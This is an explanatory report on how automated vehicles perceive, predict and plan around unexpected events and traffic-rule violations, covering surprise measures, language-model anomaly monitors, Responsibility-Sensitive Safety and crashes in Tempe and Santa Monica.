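# Whether automated vehicles can interpret unexpected events and decide what to do when a traffic rule is not followed

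## How an automated vehicle drives, and three ways a rule goes unfollowed

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle, so nobody on board has to watch the road. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with the driver's seat empty. These systems have to obey traffic law, but legislators wrote it for people, who break it, make exceptions to it, and ignore a red light when a police officer waves them through. Whether a vehicle can handle such situations is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, because someone has to decide afterwards which departures from the rules were right.

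Most of the difficulty can arise on an ordinary street. A robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph along a two-way road with cars parked on one side. A delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead, next to a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. As the robotaxi slows down, a pedestrian steps out between two of the parked cars. A human driver would brake for the pedestrian, look past the van, and probably cross the solid line to go round it without much thought.

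### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide the driving task into perception, prediction and planning, followed by a control step that operates the pedals and steering wheel. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on how driving software is changing, describes what each stage passes to the next.

Perception receives raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It uses this data to describe the type, position and velocity of each object around the vehicle, and the area where the vehicle can drive. On the street above, the description would include a stationary van, a solid line, a row of parked cars and, once in a sensor's view, a pedestrian moving towards the lane. Many systems also carry a detailed map made in advance, so the solid line may be in the vehicle's memory before any camera detects it.

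The prediction stage uses this description to forecast where everything that can move will go over the next several seconds. The pedestrian may keep walking, stop, or step back. The van may stay where it is for ten minutes or pull away in two seconds.

Planning takes the objects, the forecasts and the route, and produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Here the planner would first brake for the pedestrian. Once the pedestrian is clear, it has to choose between waiting behind the van and crossing the line. Control then turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

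The whole sequence then repeats with new sensor data. *A look under our trunk* (2026), a description of the onboard computer by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives the timescale ("within milliseconds") but no exact rate. A car at 25 mph covers about 11 metres a second, so if it replanned ten times a second, it would travel a little over a metre between plans. This repetition makes the problem easier in one way, because the vehicle does not have to settle the whole situation at once. It can slow down, collect another second of evidence and revise its plan.

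Errors also pass from one stage to the next. Suppose perception mislabels the van as the last vehicle in a queue of traffic. Prediction will forecast that the van will move off shortly, and the planner will keep the robotaxi waiting behind it. The robotaxi stays stuck even though every stage after perception works correctly.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, engineers build the stages separately, and each stage passes a readable description to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* points out that this makes faults easier to trace and lets a team replace one part without changing the others. The weakness is in how the parts fit together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, notes that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that prediction may produce futures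 the planner cannot use. For example, a detection score can give a pedestrian on the far pavement as much weight as one about to step in front of the car.

An end-to-end system learns the whole driving task together. During training, the error in the final driving output flows back through the entire network, so the early layers adjust to whatever improves the driving. The two main training methods are imitation learning, in which the network copies recorded drivers, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes an extreme design that takes a camera image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" and outputs a driving action, with no separate perception or prediction step. Other end-to-end designs still learn to detect objects or estimate depth as side tasks. The label "end-to-end"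 therefore covers very different systems, and the survey criticizes the term as overloaded.

The choice of design affects where a traffic rule can be found. In a modular planner, a programmer can write the solid-line rule as a constraint, and an investigator can later read it. A network that only imitates drivers contains no such line of code, so nobody can read off the conditions under which it will cross the line. It has learned from people who mostly kept to their own side and sometimes went round vans, so it may pick up the rule, the exception and their bad habits.

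Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses sensor data for fast reactions, while a slower one, a model trained on images and language, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. The parts exchange learned numerical representations and train together, as in an end-to-end system, but they also output explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the separate validation layer that does this checking as a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that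 this layer is needed because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road can't start over.

Waymo is describing its own product while arguing with competitors who rely on single networks, and its posts include no figures for how often the validation layer intervenes. A layer that applied traffic law strictly would keep the robotaxi behind the van until the van left. If the robotaxi is ever to go around the van, the layer must allow exceptions, and Waymo does not say what they are.

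### Three cases

"The rule was not followed" can mean three different things on this street, and they call for different abilities.

**Another road user breaks a rule.** In many places the pedestrian has no right to step out there, and the van probably should not have stopped where it did. The robotaxi's own duties are fairly clear, but it has to anticipate what others will do. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) observes that many prediction models are built on the implicit assumption that other people will comply, which leaves a vehicle unprepared when someone does not. A collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017 shows the danger. Scientific American's *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay by a researcher in autonomous systems, recounts it from press reports. An Uber test car was driving itself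 at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone, past two lanes of stationary traffic. A driver coming the other way, unable to see the Uber's lane, turned left through a gap in the traffic and hit it. The essay argues that a careful human might have noticed the blocked view and slowed down, even though the car was within the speed limit.

**The vehicle's own rules conflict, or following them would cause harm.** The van creates a mild conflict, because the robotaxi should stay on its side of the line but should also not block the road indefinitely. The conflict is more serious if the pedestrian appears too late for braking alone to prevent a collision and the only free space is across the line. Foresight does not help much here, because the vehicle may interpret the scene correctly and still have no action that satisfies every rule. It needs the rules ranked by importance, or a list of exceptions.

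**Someone with authority replaces the rule.** If a police officer beside the van waves traffic across the line, a car obeys the law by crossing and is at fault if it waits behind the van to avoid the line. The vehicle has to recognise that this person is an officer, that the gesture is an instruction, and that the instruction is meant for it. A delivery driver making the same gesture has no such authority, though he may be giving good advice.

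The robotaxi might make the same movement over the same line in each case, so a recording of its path would not show whether the movement was an error, a justified exception or obedience. The cases can also overlap, as when a second pedestrian steps out while the robotaxi is crossing on the officer's signal.

### Following a rule and reasoning about a scene

A fixed rule links a condition to an action, such as not crossing a line if it is solid or stopping if the light is red. Software can apply such a rule without a model of its purpose.

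Reasoning about a scenario takes more work. The system has to establish that the van's hazard lights are on and that its driver is carrying a parcel to a door. It has to consider what may happen next, such as the driver coming back within a minute or another pedestrian emerging from behind the van. Then it has to estimate the effects of each available action. Waiting would hold up the cars behind, while passing would put the robotaxi in the oncoming lane for a few seconds with a poor view.

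A minor collision in Las Vegas in November 2017, which the Scientific American essay also discusses, showed the gap between the two. A self-driving shuttle detected a truck reversing towards it and stopped, as a sensible rule would require. The truck driver had not seen the shuttle and kept reversing. The shuttle neither sounded its horn nor backed away, and the truck grazed its bumper. Stopping would have been enough if the truck had stopped too. The essay allows that the shuttle may have had no room to reverse, but nothing in the account suggests that it evaluated what would happen if it stayed still.

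Systems don't divide cleanly into rule-followers and reasoners on this basis, because a rule needs interpretation before anything can apply it. Manas and colleagues give an example that fits the street, a formal version of the solid-line rule with an exception for passing "a stalled vehicle if done with caution". Is a van stalled when its engine is running and its driver is ten metres away? How slowly must a car pass to be cautious? No sensor directly measures whether a vehicle is stalled or a manoeuvre is cautious. Either somebody has to turn the words into conditions that software can test, or the software has to judge the scene.

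Even rules that look numerical have this problem. Manas and colleagues ask "how safe is safe?" about the duty to keep a safe distance. A common German rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. A two-second gap at that speed is about 56 metres. Both are reasonable readings of the duty, but a car following at 53 metres satisfies only the first. Some researchers set such thresholds from records of how people drive, which makes ordinary behaviour part of the rule's meaning.

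Even a system that could perfectly forecast the results of waiting and passing would also need a standard for how much delay justifies how much risk. An imitation learner learns this standard from the drivers in its data. At Waymo, part of it is in the Critic, a separate model that reviews the driving and that engineers have tuned to catch, among other things, breaches of traffic law and uncomfortable braking. People chose those criteria and how much each one counts, just as people chose the wording of the solid-line rule.

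### Where driverless services operate in late 2026

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it for. A service may cover only certain districts, or exclude freeways. The domain limits where the vehicle drives but does much less to limit what other people do there. A blocked lane with a pedestrian beside it, for example, falls inside the domain of any city robotaxi.

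Waymo runs the largest service in the United States, though press counts of its operating areas differ. In July, Quartz (2026) listed eleven areas open to riders and four more (San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver) where the company was about to begin with its own employees. San Diego, Tampa and Denver opened on 1 September. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gave the new total as 13 metropolitan areas, but the Bloomberg table he reproduced has 14 rows, which matches Quartz's eleven plus the three new areas. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) counted 15 cities at the end of October. The fifteenth is most likely Las Vegas, where Waymo has described carrying a limited group of riders before opening to everyone. The best count of areas open to the public is therefore 14.

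Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites unnamed sources who put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, and Bloomberg's city-by-city figures suggest about the same total. The most reliable ride counts come from the California Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from its data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, and 4.08 million from July to September. These counts cast doubt on the figure in Herger's title, which he scaled up from an assumed 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. That number is about the monthly average for all of California. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* relayed the company's own national figure of 500,000 paid rides a week when the service covered ten cities.

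Tesla also has robotaxi services in Austin and Houston. The Houston zone alone covers about 250 square miles, according to a comparison in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide carry paying passengers outside the United States.

A regulator can also shrink a domain. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market where it had offered them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November three of the cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In both incidents, people with authority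 over the road had replaced its usual rules. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active work zones and will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. The cars still serve city streets, where road crews and police also redirect traffic.

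## How a vehicle notices that something unexpected is happening

Before an automated vehicle can respond to a broken or suspended rule, its software has to detect that the situation differs from the one it planned for. The situation can differ in three main ways, and a method that detects one often misses the others.

A vehicle may encounter an unfamiliar object, such as a piece of farm machinery unlike anything in its perception model's training data. A familiar object may also behave oddly, as when an approaching car does not slow for its red light. In that case, the perception model has identified the car correctly, but the forecast of the car's motion is wrong.

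Familiar objects may also combine in a way that changes what they mean. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a Tesla behind a truck carrying traffic lights. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The detections were correct, but the lights were cargo and controlled nothing. The paper calls this a semantic anomaly, a scene in which each object is ordinary but the relation between them is strange.

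### Putting a number on surprise

Odd behaviour is the easiest of these to measure because the prediction stage has already produced a forecast. Two standard measures compare that forecast with what happens.

Surprisal comes from information theory. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observation:

S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

The unit is the bit when the logarithm is to base 2. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits.

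Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes the forecast. The software starts with a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h about what the other driver will do, called the prior. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the observation x to give an updated probability P(h|x), the posterior. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, summed over the hypotheses:

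D = Σ P(h|x) log₂ [P(h|x) / P(h)]

Suppose a robotaxi has a green light and another car is approaching a red light from the side. The prior probability that this car will run the light is 0.02. If it is going to run the light, the probability that it fails to slow at a given point is 0.9. If it is going to stop, the probability is 0.05, because some drivers brake late.

The car does not slow. The probability of that observation was 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, so the surprisal is 3.9 bits. The posterior probability that the car will run the light is 0.018 / 0.067, or about 0.27, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.70 bits. The driver will probably still stop, but a 27% chance of a car crossing its path is a good reason for the robotaxi to slow down.

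If the car has still not slowed a moment later, and the same probabilities apply, the posterior rises to 0.87. This second observation carries only 1.8 bits of surprisal, because the forecast now allows for it, yet the Bayesian surprise goes up to 1.1 bits. (The calculation treats the two observations as independent, which is generous. A driver who brakes late will fail to slow at both moments.)

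An observation can also be improbable without being useful to the robotaxi. If one car in a thousand is bright orange, an orange car carries about 10 bits of surprisal, and a vehicle that braked on surprisal alone would brake for it. The orange car's Bayesian surprise is zero, however, as long as drivers of orange cars run red lights no more often than anyone else.

### Surprise in recorded traffic

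Real drivers can do more than stop or go, so a usable measure of surprise has to work with a full range of possible positions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) uses forecasts from a prediction model that Waymo trained on real traffic. The model outputs several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability and an area of uncertainty that grows further into the future.

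The researchers, who all worked at Waymo, applied the measures to two events that the company's cars recorded. In one, a car cut abruptly in front of the car to its left. In the other, a car stopped suddenly in the middle of a right turn with another vehicle behind it. To calculate surprisal, they compared a car's actual position with a forecast from one second earlier. To calculate Bayesian surprise, they compared two forecasts that the model made two seconds apart for the same moment.

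They found faults in both measures. Surprisal stays above zero even when the most likely thing happens. In the red-light example, a car that slows as expected still produces 0.1 bits. Bayesian surprise reacts to any information that narrows the forecast, even if it is unsurprising. For example, a car on a highway with its indicator on may be about to change lanes, or the driver may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. Finding out which is true changes the forecast, but neither answer would be surprising.

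Residual Information, the proposed replacement for surprisal, compares the observation with the most likely outcome and is zero when the two match. Antithesis, the proposed replacement for Bayesian surprise, counts only shifts towards outcomes that the earlier forecast had treated as unlikely. On the two recordings, Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did. Comparing against an older forecast made the peaks larger and start earlier.

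The two events were chosen because they were surprising, so they can show that the calculation works but not how often it would miss events or raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. The paper also leaves open how to filter out surprising events that do not affect the vehicle's own driving, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road. In an interview with ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2023), Dinparastdjadid said Waymo uses a surprise-based model to estimate how quickly an attentive human would react before a crash, as a benchmark for its own cars. She said the measures can also run on board, but did not say that Waymo's cars were already using them that way.

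### The 2018 crash in Tempe

All of these measures depend on the software keeping its earlier observations. An Uber test car whose software discarded them killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

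Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away, early enough for the system to stop the car.

The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between that label and "unknown object" before classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software used an object's label to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

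Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Although she was moving steadily across the road, it treated her as an object that had only just appeared. In the red-light example, the second observation raised the probability to 0.87 because the first had already raised it to 0.27, whereas Uber's software started its prediction over with each new label.

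Uber's automated driving system identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because false alarms had been a problem and unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. The company relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone and braked only after the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

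### Unfamiliar inputs and confident mistakes

Other software could detect that an object's label keeps changing and treat this as a warning, but a wrong label that stays the same is harder to catch. A classifier divides its probability among the classes it has learned, so it may label an object as one of them even when the object belongs to none, sometimes with a score close to 100%.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data, whatever label the classifier gives them. One method measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from its representations of normal driving. Another estimates the uncertainty of the network's predictions, for instance by training several networks and checking whether their predictions differ. Engineers can also train a network to reconstruct ordinary images and treat a poor reconstruction as a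 sign of something new.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested two such detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 50 appearances of semantic anomalies. These included stop signs pictured on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and out-of-place things such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. Both detectors were set to raise a false alarm on 5% of observations from normal driving. The detector that estimated uncertainty detected 30% of the anomalies, and the one that measured visual distance detected 48%.

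The uncertainty detector caught 13% of the billboard stop signs. The perception model classified them as stop signs with high confidence, which was in a sense correct, so there was no perception error to detect. Better uncertainty estimates would not fix this, because the mistake is treating a picture of a stop sign as an instruction to stop.

These detectors can also react to novelty that doesn't matter. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained one to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it scored almost perfectly. But the clean and damaged images came from different datasets, with different cameras, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the datasets apart.

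### Language models as monitors

A person can see at once that a traffic light on a truck is cargo. Elhafsi and colleagues reasoned that a large language model might have enough general knowledge to do the same. Twice a second, their system turned the camera image into a list of objects with some context, such as "near the road". It then prompted an OpenAI language model to check whether anything in the list could confuse the vehicle.

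The monitor detected 92% of the anomalies but raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. At ordinary traffic lights, the false alarm rate was 46%. The scoring favored a high detection rate, since one alert at any point while an anomaly was in view counted as a success. At two observations a second, a 22% rate means a false alarm every two or three seconds on average, and passengers would not tolerate a car that reacted to each one. When the researchers supplied a correct list of objects, the monitor detected every anomaly and false alarms fell to 8%, so most of the errors came from the step that turned images into words.

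The language model did not replace the older detectors. The language model caught 9% of the perception model's labelling mistakes, while the uncertainty detector caught 80% at a similar, very high rate of false alarms.

Large language models can be too slow to interpret a scene while a car is moving. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through a scene step by step, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 210 metres. They therefore split the task into two stages. The fast stage converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and raises an alarm if it isn't close enough to any stored example of normal experience. A slower language model then works out whether the anomaly matters,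 while the planner makes sure its fallback options remain possible, usually by slowing the car.

In the simulated driving scenes, the best version of the fast stage caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, but it again depended on a correct list of objects. A version that worked directly from camera images caught 86% at the same false alarm rate, but only when its store included normal images of the same routes. Without those images, false alarms rose to 57% because this version flagged unfamiliar streets as anomalies. The researchers tested the complete system, including the slower stage and the planner, on drones rather than cars.

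More recent work uses vision-language models, which process images directly. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested them on photographs of real roads instead of simulations. Asked only whether a scene was anomalous, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 70% of the anomalies and GPT-5 detected 77%. A much smaller open model trained for the task detected 91%, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It answered in 0.08 seconds.

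This is the strongest result of the group, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, a Google model drafted the labels, which two people then reviewed and corrected, so the small model may partly have learned to reproduce what the Google model labels as unusual. Second, half the test images were anomalous. The figures imply that the small model raises false alarms on about 3% of normal images, so if only one image in a thousand were anomalous, it would raise more than thirty false alarms for each correct one.

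It is also unclear whether models and people find the same things strange. *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) compared how 20 drivers from Lima and New York and 10 vision-language models answered questions about unusual dashcam clips. Another language model scored how well the answers agreed, from −2 to 2. Agreement between people and models averaged 0.22, and fell to about zero when the researchers excluded models from the same family as the scoring model. However, the researchers had chosen the clips on which models disagreed most with one another, so some of the gap between people and models comes from that choice.

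Shrinking a model to fit on a vehicle can cause it to miss most anomalies. Runwal and colleagues cut the time for each check from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing the model's numbers at lower precision. But with one compression method that had worked on still images, the model caught only 10.6% of anomalies on video.

The same laboratory later changed the monitor to check how the vehicle responds to a scene. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that a strange scene is harmless if the vehicle handles it properly. Their model uses the start of a clip to generate a description of what a driver should do, and the monitor compares this with what the vehicle did. Driving over a charged fire hose counts as an anomaly, but driving past a stop sign printed on a billboard does not.

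On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77% of wrong actions, with 12% false alarms. The same model detected 54%, with 7% false alarms, when asked for a judgement in a single step. In a variant of the test, the monitor detected 65 of 70 cases in which the vehicle reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which it ignored a real hazard. Missing a real hazard is the more dangerous failure, and a monitor that does so about half the time is a weak safeguard. The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. A car at 25 mph would travel more than half a kilometre before the monitor produced a result, so in this form it is only useful for reviewing a drive afterwards.

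## How a vehicle allows for people who break the rules

A measure of surprise rises only after somebody has done something unlikely. By the time a car has failed to slow for its red light, a robotaxi entering the junction may have only a second or two to react. Planning software therefore has to allow for violations before there is any sign of one, without treating every passing car as a threat.

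### Forecasts that include unlawful behaviour

Like the model in Waymo's research on surprise, most prediction software predicts several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. For example, MultiPath, which Chai and colleagues at Waymo published in 2019, starts with a fixed set of typical paths, such as carrying straight on, braking to a stop or turning left. The researchers created this set by grouping the paths in recorded traffic. For each car in a new scene, a neural network assigns a probability to every typical path and adjusts the paths to fit the scene.

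A system that learns to forecast other vehicles' paths from training data needs no special category for illegal driving. A car that runs a red light takes much the same path as one that goes through on green, so the forecast allows for a violation if it assigns some probability to the car going straight on when the light is red. That probability depends on the training data, in which nearly every driver stopped at red lights.

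Suppose one car in a thousand runs a red light. A predictor that assumes every car will stop is right 99.9% of the time and will do well on any test that counts correct forecasts in ordinary traffic, but all of its errors occur in the one case that could kill someone. This is the practical harm of assuming compliance, which Manas and colleagues criticised.

Even an unlikely violation can change the vehicle's plan. In the earlier red-light example, the chance that the other car would run the light was 2% before it did anything unusual. If the planner treats a collision as 1,000 times as bad as a short delay, going ahead is as bad, on average, as 20 short delays, while slowing down causes only one. By the same arithmetic, the robotaxi should slow down for any driver whose chance of running the light is above one in a thousand. If a developer weighted collisions much more heavily, the car would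 slow down at every green light.

Some methods deliberately leave out the possibility that other road users will break traffic rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one by Althoff and colleagues, which calculates the area that another road user could reach but excludes behaviour for which that road user alone would be to blame. They do this because software that counted every physically possible movement would find almost no safe path on a two-way road, where an oncoming driver can swerve into the robotaxi's lane in about a second.

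### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known attempt to decide which behaviour a car must allow for, uses no probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed the model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to turn the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas that software can check.

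They start with a car in the middle of a busy highway, with other cars on all sides. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. RSS therefore has a narrower aim. The car should never cause a crash, and it should compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can. The model has five rules:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
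2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The third rule matters most when other people break the rules. A robotaxi with a green light has priority, but it can use that priority only if the drivers facing a red light stop. If one of them does not, the green light does not excuse hitting that driver's car. The robotaxi also does not have to brake for every car approaching a stop sign on a side road, because it may assume that the driver will yield until the driver shows otherwise.

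Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the first rule into a minimum following distance:

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here d is the gap between the two cars, v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The rear car takes time t to respond and accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

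The formula covers the case where the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, since that car also moves forward while it brakes.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

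If the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous, and once the response time is over, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. This provably keeps it from hitting the front car, because two cars must be dangerously close before they can collide, and when they first get that close, the rear car still has just enough room to stop. The software can run this check separately for each neighbouring car and then apply the strictest limit.

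RSS has similar formulas for sideways movement and for cars that face each other. In the second case both cars have to brake, but the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. A robotaxi that had crossed the centre line to pass a van would therefore have to brake harder than an oncoming car.

A further layer deals with drivers who do not respond as they should. If, for example, the car in the next lane drifts towards the robotaxi and keeps coming, the software projects that car's present motion forward and looks for a manoeuvre, such as braking or moving over, that ends the danger. The manoeuvre must not break the robotaxi's obligations to anyone else, so the robotaxi may not swerve into a third car to avoid the drifting one.

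### What counts as foreseeable

In the example, raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² reduces the minimum gap from 40.4 metres to 22.0, although nothing on the road is different.

When the robotaxi is the rear car, b_min describes its own brakes, which its developer can test. When it merges in front of another car, b_min is an assumption about how hard the driver behind will brake. The value assumed can determine whether merging into a 30-metre gap counts as reckless or acceptable.

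The value of b_max is always an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake. If that car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap grows from 40.4 metres to 45.4, and if it will brake at no more than 6, the gap shrinks to 32.0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider an infinite b_max, which means treating every car ahead as stationary. The gap is then 65.4 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. But with any finite b_max, the proof no longer holds if the car in front brakes harder than that value.

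In a model like this, behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it falls within the chosen limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of how to express a vehicle's obligations in logic, describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues seem to agree, since they want regulators to set the limits.

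The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. An engineer from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, chaired the working group, and Intel contributed RSS as a starting point. The standard lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so one developer could follow it with a 40-metre gap and another with a 22-metre gap. But it does require developers to state their assumptions, so a regulator can dispute specific ones.

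Critics have also questioned the value of the proof. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, notes that the proof assumes other vehicles also act responsibly. RSS can therefore guarantee that a car will not cause a crash but not that it will avoid being in one, which may matter more to a passenger. In fairness, nobody can guarantee that on a public road, and the layer for evasive manoeuvres can help avoid some crashes that others cause. However, that layer starts only when the situation is already dangerous, and its forecast is much cruder than a learned one.

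The algebra looks sound. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, software that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove that cars travelling along a lane do not collide. But this proof relies on the same assumptions, and RSS also assumes that the car perceives the scene correctly. Uber's software in Tempe at times treated Elaine Herzberg as a stationary object, and a distance formula would not have helped if her speed was entered as zero. Mobileye's researchers deal with sensing errors separately, through redundant sensors.

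*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) left the fourth and fifth rules out of its analysis as too vague to formalise, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do define the fifth mathematically. The fourth, on limited visibility, is harder to formalise because the right speed past a parked van depends on who might be behind it. A child is far more likely to be there outside a school at half past eight than on an industrial estate at midnight.

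### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released preliminary findings in March, based partly on video from the car and a school camera.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, which suggests that she was almost clear. The Santa Monica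 Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* reported that, according to police, she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published after the collision, gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph. It says that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

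Waymo calls its standard model of such a driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The imagined driver is sober and already looking at the right part of the road, so the model sets a higher standard than the average motorist. The first of its two parts estimates when the driver responds, using the idea of surprise from the previous section. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the response time depends on how quickly evidence of a conflict builds up, and that Waymo fitted this relation to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The modeled driver responds sooner to a child who bursts out from behind an SUV than to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane.

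The second part is the braking, which the 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes as deceleration that increases at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum.

Like the RSS formula, the model has adjustable parameters. Waymo's testing paper says that the company can make the comparison stricter by changing the response time, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of the human population. Waymo's post does not say which setting produced the 14 mph figure.

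The post also does not include the calculation, so an outsider cannot repeat it. Peer review may have covered the general method but could not have covered a crash that had just happened. Most of the expertise is also in-house. Even *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a later model of how people avoid collisions, had four authors from Waymo, and the company funded part of the work at Delft University of Technology. These problems do not show that the figure is wrong. If both had approached at 17 mph, a person who reacted more slowly than a computer would have hit the girl at a higher speed.

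A serious objection to Waymo's comparison is that it begins only when the child appears, because Waymo uses the model to test how a car responds to a conflict that someone else has started. A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might already have been going more slowly.

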